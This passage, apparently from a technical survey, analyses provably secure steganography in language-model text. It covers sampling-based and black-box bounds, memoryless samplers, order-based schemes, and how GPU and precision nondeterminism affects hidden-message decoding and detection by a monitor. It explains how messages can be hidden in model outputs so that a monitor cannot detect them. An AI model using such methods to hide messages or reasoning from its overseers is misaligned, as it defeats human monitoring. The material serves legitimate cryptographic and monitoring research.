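In practice the keyed function is only pseudorandom, so the scheme is computationally rather than perfectly secure. Any monitor who could detect the stegotexts could distinguish the keyed function from a truly random one equally well.

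### Why sampling access is necessary

Hopper and colleagues also prove that a secure encoder needs at least the ability to sample from the cover distribution. If the encoder is a self-contained program, it can be run on a fresh random key and a random message, and the first document it produces serves as a sample. An efficient test that could tell such documents from genuine ones would also detect hidden messages, so the encoder would not be secure. Anyone who can build a secure encoder can therefore build a sampler for the cover distribution. This holds even if the encoder only has to be secure against a monitor who sees a single text and knows the message it may contain.

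The scheme also needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers can turn any such function into the keyed function that the scheme uses. Conversely, if a secure scheme can hide a message longer than its key, one-way functions must exist. The text and the message look unrelated to a monitor without the key, but the key and the text together determine the message, so the text and message contain less randomness than they appear to. Hopper and colleagues show that this gap is enough to build a pseudorandom generator, which can exist only if one-way functions do. For an encoder with sampling access, secure steganography with keys shorter than the message is therefore possible exactly when one-way functions exist.

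The theorem changes little for an encoder that runs its own copy of a language model, because its samples still come from $P_{\text{enc}}$. But an encoder that can sample from the same service whose output the monitor takes as the reference doesn't have to know the model's version, precision or sampling settings. If the provider replaces the model, the encoder's samples change along with everyone else's.

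Hopper and colleagues call the sampler the weakest point of all their constructions, because the proofs assume that its draws are independent and that it can draw repeatedly from the same history. A person who has to write the same email forty times remembers the earlier versions, so the draws are not independent. A language model meets both conditions if the service lets the user continue a given text. If the service only returns complete replies, the encoder has to treat a whole reply as one document.

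### The price in samples

Two draws per document are enough to send one unreliable bit. To send $w$ bits in one document, the encoder draws documents until the keyed function maps one to those $w$ bits, which takes about $2^w$ draws on average.

*Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proves that no black-box encoder can avoid this requirement. A black-box encoder can sample from the source but otherwise knows only a lower limit on the source's randomness. The proof considers sources that draw each document uniformly at random from a secret set containing $H$ of the $S$ conceivable documents.

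If the encoder sends a document that it did not draw, it has to guess which documents are in the secret set. The guess is wrong with probability at least $1 - H/S$, and a monitor who can check membership then has proof that the document did not come from the cover distribution. A secure encoder must therefore almost always send documents that it has drawn. After $N$ draws it has at most $N$ different documents, and the decoder reads each as one message, so the encoder can send at most $N$ of the $2^w$ possible messages. It needs a number of draws comparable to $2^w$ to have a good chance of sending the right one. The full proof extends this argument to sequences of documents and to monitors with limited computing power.

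If the decoder fails with probability $\rho$ and the monitor's advantage is $\varepsilon$, the average number of draws per document is at least

$$\frac{2^w}{e}\left(\frac12 - \rho - \frac{\varepsilon S}{S-H}\right)$$

For a scheme that never fails and gives the monitor no advantage, the bound is $2^w/(2e)$, or about $0.18 \cdot 2^w$. Relaxing these requirements helps the encoder very little. If the secret set contains half of all documents, accepting a failure rate of 5% and an advantage of 0.1 for the monitor only halves the bound. The bound describes the worst case, so the encoder may be able to beat it on a particular source, but only if it knows something more about that source.

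The number of draws rises steeply as the encoder hides more bits in each document. To send an 80-bit message at one bit per document, the encoder makes about 160 draws and sends 80 documents. At 8 bits per document, it sends only 10 documents but needs about 2,560 draws. Putting all 80 bits into one document would take about $10^{24}$ draws.

Dedić and colleagues also describe a scheme, STF, that comes within a factor of about 5.4 of the bound. If the encoder draws a document it has already rejected, the keyed function would give the same output and the encoder would reject the document again, which would distort the distribution. STF uses a fresh random output instead. This keeps the distribution exact if the keyed function is truly random, but the decoder then usually reads the wrong bits. The failure rate per document is at most about $2^w$ times the probability of the most likely document.

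This guarantee is nearly useless for single tokens. In the four-token example, the most likely token has probability 0.4, so the bound on the failure rate for one bit is 80%. If ten tokens form one document, the most likely document has probability $0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$, and sending one bit fails at most about once in 5,000 documents. Sending 8 bits per document fails up to 2.7% of the time, and the encoder has to generate about 2,560 tokens for every ten it sends.

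STF needs a counter that the encoder and decoder keep synchronized. A second scheme, STL, has no counter, which reintroduces a small bias. A given document always stands for the same bits, so an encoder who sends the same bits repeatedly chooses from the same part of the distribution each time. For $l$ documents, this gives the monitor an advantage of at most about $l^2 \cdot 2^{2w}$ times the probability of the most likely document. For 100 documents, each ten tokens long and carrying one bit, this bound is above 1, so it gives no guarantee. With 40 tokens per document, it falls to about $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

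Explicit probabilities thus make steganography more efficient, and Dedić and colleagues conclude that any significant improvement in efficiency must come from assumptions about the source. Seeded sampling is an intermediate case. In *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, Pang and Bai (2025) show that a model interface that accepts a seed and returns only tokens can replace explicit probabilities, because a decoder with the key can repeat the encoder's seeded draws.

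### A sampler that forgets

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich objected in 2006 that they knew of no naturally occurring source that anyone could sample conditional on a given history. Artificial sources allowed this, but their output would have looked suspicious. Language models have since greatly weakened this objection, at least where machine-written text is unremarkable. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich's analysis of bad samplers remains relevant because a sampler can still work from an incomplete history.

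Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich study a sampler that draws each document based only on the $\alpha$ documents before it, so its output is a Markov process of order $\alpha$. For a public-key scheme based on rejection sampling, they prove that such a sampler is good enough if and only if no efficient test can distinguish the real source from its best order-$\alpha$ approximation. Any test that distinguishes the two also detects the stegotexts. This is the computational counterpart of the rule that a perfect hiding scheme's stegotexts diverge from the real covers exactly as much as its model does.

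One example uses digital photographs. The encoder takes many pictures of a motionless scene, cuts each into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, and assembles a new picture by choosing each tile from a shot in which it carries the required bit. This method acts as a sampler with no memory, so it is secure only if every tile is independent of its neighbours. If a cloud darkened half of the shots, the method would be insecure because the finished picture would mix dark and bright tiles.

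Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich construct a source for which forgetting a single document makes detection almost certain. In the simplest case, each document consists of a fresh random number and a digital signature that covers this number and the one in the previous document. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A sampler that cannot see the previous document has to substitute a random number for the one it contained, and with 160-bit numbers it has practically no chance of picking the right one. The signature it returns is genuine but covers the wrong pair of numbers, so the monitor can check it and know that the text is not an ordinary one.

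In the general construction, each signature covers the current number and the $\alpha$ numbers before it, but the sampler remembers one document too few to know them all. The source computes the signature from a hash of the numbers, constructed so that the remaining documents reveal nothing about the missing number. If computing discrete logarithms is hard, as much of modern cryptography assumes, an efficient monitor detects with probability close to 1 any encoder that relies on this sampler. An encoder with a stock of $q$ genuine texts can resend them, but a monitor who collects $q+1$ texts will find either a duplicate or an invalid signature.

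Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich call this source pathological. Ordinary prose contains no signatures, but it has weaker constraints of the same type, and the damage from losing earlier text depends on what that text controls. A model may give the main character a new name if it has lost the beginning of a story, or answer a different question if it has lost the prompt. One such error can give the monitor more evidence than thousands of slightly wrong probabilities.

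Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich write in their conclusion that incomplete or incorrect information can never yield properly distributed texts. This is true of encoders that generate the texts themselves, but it is too strong as a general claim because an encoder can also rearrange a genuine text.

### Hiding a bit in the order of two letters

*Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, by Ryabko and Ryabko, describes a perfectly secure scheme for an encoder that does not know the source's probabilities. The source produces letters independently, always with the same probabilities. The encoder cannot rewind the source or get a second draw.

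Suppose the only letters are a and b, where a has probability $p$. The encoder cuts the source's output into pairs. The pairs ab and ba both have probability $p(1-p)$, whatever $p$ is, so the choice between them can carry a bit. When the source produces either one, the encoder sends ab for a 0 and ba for a 1. It passes on aa and bb unchanged, and these carry no message bits.

In an example from the paper, the source produces

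$$\text{aa ba ba aa ab ba aa aa bb}$$

and the encrypted message begins with 0110. The four mixed pairs take these bits in turn, so the encoder sends

$$\text{aa ab ba aa ba ab aa aa bb}$$

The decoder ignores aa and bb and reads the bits from the rest. It makes no errors and needs no probabilities.

The encoder preserves the distribution of pairs. It sends ab when the source produces ab or ba, which has probability $2p(1-p)$, and the message bit is 0, which has probability 1/2. It therefore sends ab with probability $p(1-p)$, which is also the probability that the source produces ab. The same holds for ba, and the encoder leaves the other pairs unchanged. John von Neumann used this symmetry to get fair coin tosses from a biased coin.

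The scheme is a counterexample to the strict claim that the encoder must know the exact cover distribution. The encoder neither knows nor estimates any letter's probability, so there is no estimation error for the monitor to find. As *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* points out, the encoder does not need a key to hide the message's existence. The monitor can extract the bits as easily as the decoder can, but they look the same as the bits in any innocent text. The encoder still has to encrypt the message first, and perfect security requires truly random bits.

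With an alphabet of any size, two different letters in a pair carry one bit and two equal letters carry none. The average number of bits per letter is

$$\frac12\Big(1 - \sum_x P(x)^2\Big)$$

A fair binary source has $\sum P(x)^2 = \tfrac12$, so it yields 0.25 bits per letter. A binary source with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 yields 0.16 bits. The four-token example yields 0.35 bits per token, although each token contains about 1.85 bits of randomness.

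Longer blocks do better, because every rearrangement of a block is equally likely. The block bac has six rearrangements. Six is not a power of two, so the encoder divides them into a group of four and a group of two. It picks the group of four with probability 4/6 and uses it to send two bits, or picks the group of two with probability 2/6 and uses it to send one. Each rearrangement still has probability 1/6, and the block carries 5/3 bits on average. As the blocks grow, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the entropy of the source, the maximum for any scheme.

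### When letters depend on one another

Ryabko and Ryabko state that their scheme relies heavily on independence. In English, "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" are not equally likely, and an encoder that swapped words to send bits would soon produce odd sentences.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* extends the idea to Markov sources, for which the encoder needs to know only an upper limit $k on the memory. Two blocks are certain to be equally likely if every string of $k+1$ letters occurs equally often in both. The encoder must also keep the first and last $k$ letters of each block, so that the strings of $k+1$ letters that cross into neighbouring blocks stay the same.

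For $k = 1$, the blocks aaba and abaa meet these conditions. Both begin and end with a, and both contain the pairs aa, ab and ba once each. Their probabilities are therefore products of the same factors, so they are equal. If each letter in fact depends on the previous two, the symmetry fails. The block aaba contains the triples aab and aba, while abaa contains aba and baa, so the two blocks can have different probabilities. An encoder who assumed $k = 1$ would then distort the distribution without noticing.

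Natural-language text often violates the assumption of finite memory, as the same paper acknowledges. A language model with a limited context window strictly has finite memory, because its output depends only on the tokens in the window, but $k$ is then the window's length, which can be many thousands of tokens. Two different blocks can match in the required way only if some passage of $k$ tokens appears more than once in the block, word for word. Ordinary text contains no such repetitions, so the scheme would be perfectly secure but unable to carry a hidden message.

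Looking for equally likely tokens at a single position does not help much either, because the encoder would have to compute the probabilities to find them, and exact ties are rare in a language model.

The paper also proves that an encoder with only one text from the source still needs some assumptions about the source. Suppose the source picks uniformly from a set containing half of all $n$-bit strings, and the set is so irregular that no description of it is much shorter than a complete list. An encoder that replaces one string with another must be sure that the new one is also in the set. If it hides a fixed number of bits per letter with perfect security, its program must contain so much information about the set that the program's length grows exponentially with $n$. An encoder that can draw repeatedly from the source needs only a short program, even in this case, but the number of draws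 grows exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

Whole texts can satisfy the independence assumption even when tokens do not. Suppose a sender has an innocent reason to publish several replies that a model wrote independently to the same prompt. Each reply then counts as one letter from an enormous alphabet. Two replies are practically never identical, so their order can carry one bit. Ten replies can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, which can carry at most about 21.8 bits. The encoder doesn't need to know the model's weights, precision or sampling settings, only that they stayed the same for every reply. If the provider changed the model after the third reply, the orders would no longer be equally likely.

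The table lists what each kind of access achieves and what it costs.

| Access assumed | Kind of security | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit probabilities of every next token | Perfect with an exact coupling and truly random message bits; computational with ordinary encryption | One model run per token; the probabilities must equal the reference exactly |
| Repeated draws from any history, one bit at a time | Computational; the distribution is exact if the keyed function is truly random | Up to two draws per document; at least about a quarter of the bits arrive wrong and need repetition |
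| Repeated draws from any history, $w$ bits at a time | Computational | About $2^w$ draws per document, and never fewer than about $0.18 \cdot 2^w$ on the worst sources |
| Repeated draws from a sampler with a short memory | Computational, but only if no efficient test can detect the missing memory | The same number of draws; almost certain detection in the worst case |
| One genuine sequence of independent letters | Perfect with truly random message bits | 0.25 bits a letter for pairs from a fair binary source; close to the full entropy with long blocks |
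| One genuine sequence from a Markov source with a known limit on its memory | Perfect with truly random message bits | Close to the full entropy with long blocks; practically nothing if the memory is as long as a language model's context |

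## Measured differences between copies of the same model

An encoder that works from explicit probabilities is perfectly secure only if those probabilities exactly equal the monitor's reference. Two computers that run the same weights on the same text rarely produce exactly equal probabilities, because they round their sums differently. Researchers have mostly studied these differences because they want to repeat experiments on language models, but their measurements also show how far an encoder's probabilities are likely to be from the reference.

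### One sum with two results

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because BF16 rounds each sum back down.

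The 32-bit format FP32 has much finer steps, about one ten-millionth between 1 and 2, and both orders give the same result in it. But the same paper includes another sum, of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose last bits depend on the order even in FP32. More digits make the differences smaller and rarer but don't remove them.

### What changes the order

A language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) can split such a sum into pieces, add up each piece on a separate core, and combine the partial sums. The low-level routine that does this is called a kernel. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication, and how a kernel splits the sum affects the last bits of the result.

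The kernels that language models use to generate text normally combine partial sums in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, a common explanation for varying results, is not the main cause. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads.

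The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum among several cores. One user's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, which that user cannot see.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

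The type of GPU matters too. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that modern GPUs multiply matrices on special units called tensor cores, whose rounding rules are undocumented and differ between generations. Some software also tries several kernels and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three types of GPU, it chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape, because two candidates were almost equally fast. Splitting a model across several GPUs also changes how additions are grouped, and Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

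### How much the probabilities vary

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how the batch affects token probabilities. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs (A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910. The models answered ten exam questions, each in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions. They ran each configuration 50 times in BF16 and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every position until the texts of any two runs diverged, so that all the probabilities were conditional on the same preceding text.

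For each token they calculated the standard deviation and the range (highest value minus lowest) of its probability over the 50 runs. About 90% of the ranges were below 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% reached 5 points. These figures understate the variation where it matters, because most of the ten leading tokens have probabilities close to 0 and hardly vary. The ranges and standard deviations were large for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and were similar at, say, 0.2 and 0.8.

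Fu and colleagues trace this pattern to the softmax function. The model's scores vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. But with two candidate tokens, a small change $s$ in the difference between their scores changes the probability $p$ of the first by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,s$$

If $s$ is 0.06, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.015, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.0006. An encoder cannot avoid the positions where probabilities change more, because tokens that are almost certain carry almost none of the message.

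The results were similar across all four models and all four chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The variation grew with batch size, but Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches. The findings may be compatible, because Fu and colleagues put each question in a batch with others, while Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size.

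### Small shifts and different texts

In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding (temperature 0) in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The least stable model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out long chains of reasoning. In BF16, its accuracy on 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, and the standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in FP32. A Qwen model of similar size that does not write long chains of reasoning had standard deviations of 1.7 points and 211 tokens in BF16.

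The numbers are a poor measure of the distance between distributions, because greedy decoding magnifies small differences. In one example from the paper, the words "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and everything after that word may change. Yet the total variation distance between the two distributions is only about 0.03.

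Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 and averaged over 64 answers to each AIME problem. The standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's accuracy across six configurations was then only 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 points in FP32. Chance alone could produce differences this large, and rounding cannot explain why accuracy varied more in FP32, the more precise format.

Cooper and colleagues ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs and recorded the gap between the two highest token scores at 2.6 million positions to see how often near ties occur. In BF16, changing the GPU type shifted this gap by a median of 0.063, and the gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. Changing the GPU type therefore rarely flips the token at any one position but is likely to flip one somewhere in a long text. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 31% to 100% of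 problems had different greedy answers on at least two of the GPUs.

The share of positions with a gap below a small value is roughly proportional to that value. Reducing the rounding error to a tenth therefore reduces the number of flipped tokens to about a tenth, and only exact agreement eliminates them.

### The distance between two copies

In *STEALTH*, William Fleshman had models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, running in BF16 at temperature 1, write comments on news articles. He then computed the token probabilities of the same texts on an H100 and an A6000. The total variation distance between the two GPUs averaged 0.8% to 1.4% per token, and no position had bit-identical probabilities on both.

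Changing the method of computation on one GPU produced a distance about as large as changing the type of GPU. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between token-by-token replay and scoring the finished text in one pass was 0.95% on the same GPU, and the distance between the two types of GPU was 0.94%.

Fleshman also measured how often two copies pick different tokens from the same random numbers. He used a sampling rule called the exponential race, which gives every token a random number, divides it by the token's probability, and picks the token with the smallest result. A change in the probabilities alters the winner only if the race was close. If the distance between the distributions is $D$, the chance of different tokens satisfies

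$$D \le \Pr[\text{different tokens}] \le \frac{2D}{1+D}$$

The lower limit holds for any way of drawing from two distributions. In the four-token example, $D$ is 0.05, so the upper limit is about 9.5%. The exponential race picks different tokens 6.4% of the time.

Each row of the table compares a copy with the BF16 model that generated the text. The distances in the first row were measured, and those in the other rows follow from the inequality.

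| Copy | Different token picked | Total variation distance per token |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in BF16, scoring the text in one pass | 0.9–1.2% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Same model with 8-bit weights | 3.8–4.9% | between 1.9% and 4.9% |
| Same model with 4-bit weights | 8.4–12.1% | between 4.4% and 12.1% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 23.5–36.9% | between 13% and 37% |

Pinsker's inequality implies that the KL divergence is at least $2D^2$ nats. For a distance of 1% per token, this bound is 0.0002 nats, as in the earlier example of a fair choice sampled at 0.51. By the $3/\delta$ rule, a monitor who can compute both distributions exactly needs at most about 15,000 tokens to tell two such copies apart. For a 4-bit copy, the distance is at least 4.4%, so fewer than 800 tokens are enough. A real monitor often cannot compute both distributions, and then the direction of the differences matters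 as much as their size.

### Random variation and systematic shifts

When the batch changes, rounding errors may raise a token's probability at one position and lower it at the next. Text with no hidden message contains the same variation when it comes from a busy server. A new model version or a different temperature shifts the probabilities in the same way every time the model processes the same text.

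Suppose a reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the difference between their scores shifts by 0.063, the median that Cooper and colleagues measured. If the shift always favours the first token, that token's probability becomes 0.8099, and the monitor needs about 9,600 tokens to detect the change. If the shift is equally likely to go either way at each position, the probability is either 0.8099 or 0.7897, and averages 0.7998. A monitor who does not know the direction at each position can test only the average, and needs about 26 million tokens to distinguish it from 0.8. Even this difference disappears if honest texts contain the same variation.

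In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) propose a single number to summarise this variation. They measure how much a model's answers vary at a nominal temperature of 0, and look for the temperature at which a stable reference model would vary equally. This is a useful summary for greedy decoding, but it would exaggerate the effect on ordinary sampling. In the example above, random shifts of 0.063 have the same average effect as raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.0009. Fu and colleagues also point out that rounding errors can reverse the ranking of tokens, which temperature preserves.

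Rounding errors are predictable to someone who knows how they arose. An encoder that always runs alone on one type of GPU makes the same errors whenever it processes the same text in the same way. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that accumulated rounding errors can act as a signature of the hardware and software. A monitor who can reproduce these errors can treat them like any other known mismatch.

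Quantization error is also only partly systematic. Errors in the stored weights are fixed, but some 8-bit methods also round the numbers that pass through the model. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn texts into lists of numbers. With one 8-bit method that sets its rounding scale during the run, these numbers changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch, compared with about 0.0001 for 16-bit numbers on a GPU. Fleshman found that moving an 8-bit copy from an H100 to an A6000 changed the chosen token 4% to 6% of the time, about as often as replacing the BF16 model with an 8-bit one. Much of the error in these 8-bit copies therefore seems to depend on the hardware and may vary from position to position.

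A systematic difference can also look like random variation. The standard prompt template for one Llama model includes the current date. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, when tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on different GPUs, and up to 37.6% of outputs diverged for that reason alone. The researchers then fixed the date. An encoder with the wrong date in its prompt would have the same problem even on identical hardware.

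### What an encoder inherits

Suppose the encoder is the deployed system itself, and its operator replaces the random number generator with encrypted message bits. Let $s$ stand for everything that affects the rounding of a particular request, such as the other requests in the batch and the GPU that handles it, and let $w_s$ be the probability of that state. An honest request in state $s$ produces a text drawn from $P_s$. With a hiding method that adds no distortion, so does a request that carries a message. As long as the choice to hide a message doesn't affect the state, both kinds of text follow the same overall distribution:

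$$P_{\text{ref}}(x) = P_{\text{enc}}(x) = \sum_s w_s P_s(x)$$

The encoder doesn't need to know $s$, $w_s$ or any of the rounding errors. It uses the probabilities the system has just computed, so its texts vary exactly as texts without hidden messages do. An outsider who draws samples from the same service also gets this variation.

An outsider who downloads the weights does not automatically have the exact cover distribution. Their computer may have a different GPU, process one request at a time, and store the weights in 4 bits to save memory. The first two differences typically change the probabilities by about 1% per token, and the third changes them by several times as much. These differences distinguish the outsider's texts from innocent ones only if the innocent texts come from a different setup, such as one provider's servers.

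Text from a busy server follows the right distribution, but the decoder doesn't know which other requests shared the batch, so a bit-exact scheme can lose the whole message.

### Reproducing the probabilities exactly

The simplest remedy is a more precise number format. When Yuan and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model on 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its greedy answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores most of the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

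The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab go further by fixing the order of additions, so that other users' requests no longer affect the results on a given machine. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller Qwen model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A better kernel for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, reduced this to 42 seconds. The results can still change with a different GPU or software version.

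Cooper and colleagues extended exact agreement to different GPU types with ReproFuse, which chooses the order of additions from the matrix sizes alone and avoids the tensor cores. Multiplications by the model's weights gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, ReproFuse produced the same greedy answers on all three GPUs, and in the twelfth a single token differed. It was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

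A bit-exact decoder needs identical probabilities, and copies that give the same greedy answers may still have probabilities that differ in their last bits. With ReproFuse, the A100 and L40S agreed exactly on the gap between the two highest scores at 98.4% of positions, but comparisons with the H100 showed exact agreement at only 9.6%. ReproFuse leaves attention and some smaller operations to standard kernels, and these still round differently on the H100.

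Fleshman tested 64-bit numbers and found that several operations in a widely used software library silently switched back to 32 bits. After he corrected this, rounding differences between the H100 and A6000 no longer disrupted decoding. But a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters needs 61 to 74 gigabytes of memory at 64 bits. On smaller models, generating each token took 2.5 to 5.5 times as long as it did with his own scheme in BF16.

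An operator can also leave the deployed system unchanged and have its calculation repeated exactly afterwards. Cankaya finds that this works for common software without the slower deterministic settings, if the operator records the right information about the original run. The software must also avoid atomic operations, which can add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. The person repeating the calculation doesn't need identical hardware, because Cankaya's program can emulate several types of NVIDIA GPU. But emulation can be slow. Cooper and colleagues describe another emulator, Hawkeye, that runs on ordinary processors and is about ten times slower.

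A decoder with the record and a suitable emulator could recover the encoder's exact probabilities. A monitor with the same record could compute the honest distribution for each request instead of treating the rounding errors as random. If the record also included the random numbers that an honest system should have used, the monitor could check every token, but the usual assumption is that the monitor sees only the texts.

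Fleshman shows that if the encoder and decoder both switch to 64-bit arithmetic while innocent texts still come from BF16 servers, a monitor with both versions of the model can detect the difference given enough comments. Deterministic arithmetic helps both secrecy and decoding only if the system that writes the innocent texts also uses it.

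## Decoding experiments with mismatched encoders and decoders

Moving a language model from one type of GPU to another changes its token probabilities by about 1%. A monitor has to read thousands of tokens to detect a change that small, but a decoder using a bit-exact scheme usually loses the message within the first few tokens.

### How one shifted boundary spoils the rest of a message

Ziegler and colleagues use arithmetic coding, a data compression method that treats the whole encrypted message as a single number. The encoder sends the token whose interval contains the number, divides that interval among the possible next tokens, and repeats until only one message fits in the remaining interval. Yan and Murawaki illustrate range coding, a close relative, with a 16-bit message read as the number 20,219 on a scale from 0 to 65,536. A first token with probability 0.65 takes the interval from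 0 to 42,598.4, and the encoder keeps adding tokens until the remaining interval uniquely identifies 20,219. The decoder repeats the narrowing using the tokens it receives.

Now suppose the message is the number 0.402. The encoder's model gives token B the interval from 0.400 to 0.750, so the encoder sends B. The number lies 0.57% of the way into this interval, and all the later tokens together do nothing but pin down that position. The decoder's model starts B's interval at 0.405 instead. Even if every later step is identical on both computers, the decoder ends up 0.57% of the way into the wrong interval:

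$$0.405 + 0.0057 \times 0.345 \approx 0.407$$

In binary, 0.402 begins 0.01100110 and 0.407 begins 0.01101000. The decoder gets the first four digits right and the fifth wrong. Later digits are no better than guesses, so about half of them will match by chance.

Later tokens cannot repair the damage because they carry information only about the position inside B's interval. A practical decoder writes down each binary digit as soon as it is settled and then zooms in on the half of the scale that remains, which doubles the error each time. An error of 0.005 grows to 0.01, then to 0.02, and after eight digits it is larger than the whole remaining scale. A boundary that is off by $e$ therefore leaves roughly

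$$\log_2 \frac{1}{e}$$

correct digits, or 7.6 for an error of 0.005. The example did worse because 0.402 and 0.407 happen to lie on opposite sides of 0.40625, where the fifth digit changes.

Decoding errors can be much larger if the two computers order the tokens differently on the scale. This can happen when two tokens are nearly tied, because many programs sort tokens by probability. Yuan and colleagues observed a near tie between "know" and "have". An encoder using the first run's probabilities places "know" between 0 and 0.4975, while a decoder using the second run's probabilities places "have" first and "know" between 0.4665 and 0.9329. The decoder then recovers a message number of 0.2 as about 0.65, so even the first digit is wrong.

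Adler and Tang ran into the same problem in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026), where they used a language model to compress text. They compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short pieces of Jane Austen's *Emma* with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 on one MacBook Pro, then decompressed them with the same model on another MacBook Pro with a newer chip. Ordinary arithmetic coding recovered none of the files. Usually only the first one or two tokens were right. An article about the Russian film *Crush* came back as an advertisement that began "Crushers, Breakers and Grinding Mills". Adler and Tang suggest that the first token is decoded correctly because the interval is still almost correct for the first few bits.

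A mismatch is more damaging in compression in one respect, because a wrong token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, and the encoder and decoder soon work on entirely different texts. A steganographic decoder receives the encoder's text, so it always conditions on the right words, as long as it splits them into the same tokens as the encoder. It still loses the message because it loses the position on the scale.

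### Bit-exact schemes on mismatched computers

In *STEALTH*, Fleshman also tested the decoding of messages hidden in news comments by arithmetic coding or Discop. He used Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), all in BF16. He first kept the encoder and decoder on the same hardware and varied the decoder's method of computation, number format, quantization and model size. He then kept the configuration fixed and changed the GPU, writing the comments on an H100 and decoding them on an A6000.

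The table gives the share of messages that the decoder recovered. The ranges cover all three model families.

| Decoder | Arithmetic coding | Discop |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and GPU, token-by-token replay | 100% | 100% |
| Same model on a different GPU, token-by-token replay | 0% | 0% |
| Same model and GPU, scoring the text in one pass | 0% | 0.5–1.5% |
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights | 0% | 0% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 0% | 0% |

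The row for one-pass scoring covers decoders in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The paper is slightly inconsistent about Discop, since its text reports no successes after a change of format. Either way, almost every message was lost even when the decoder had the right weights and GPU and only had to process the finished text in one pass.

With arithmetic coding, the decoder recovered 5 to 7 correct bits before its first error when it had the same model as the encoder, and 1 to 4 bits in the other configurations. The rule of thumb above predicts about the same. A boundary on the scale is the total probability of all the tokens before it, so if both computers list the tokens in the same order, the total variation distance limits how far the boundary can move. This distance averaged about 1% per token for one-pass scoring, which gives 6 to 7 bits, and ranged from 4.4% to 12.1% for 4-bit copies, which gives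 3 to 4.5 bits. These are only estimates, but they explain why improving accuracy helps so little, since halving the error in the probabilities saves only one more bit of the message.

Discop should in principle be less sensitive, since it does not treat the message as one long number. In the simplest version, each token carries its own bit or none. But the full version arranges the whole vocabulary in a Huffman tree, built by repeatedly joining the two least likely branches. Fleshman points out that a small change in the probability of even a rare token can alter the order of these joins, and therefore the path to other tokens.

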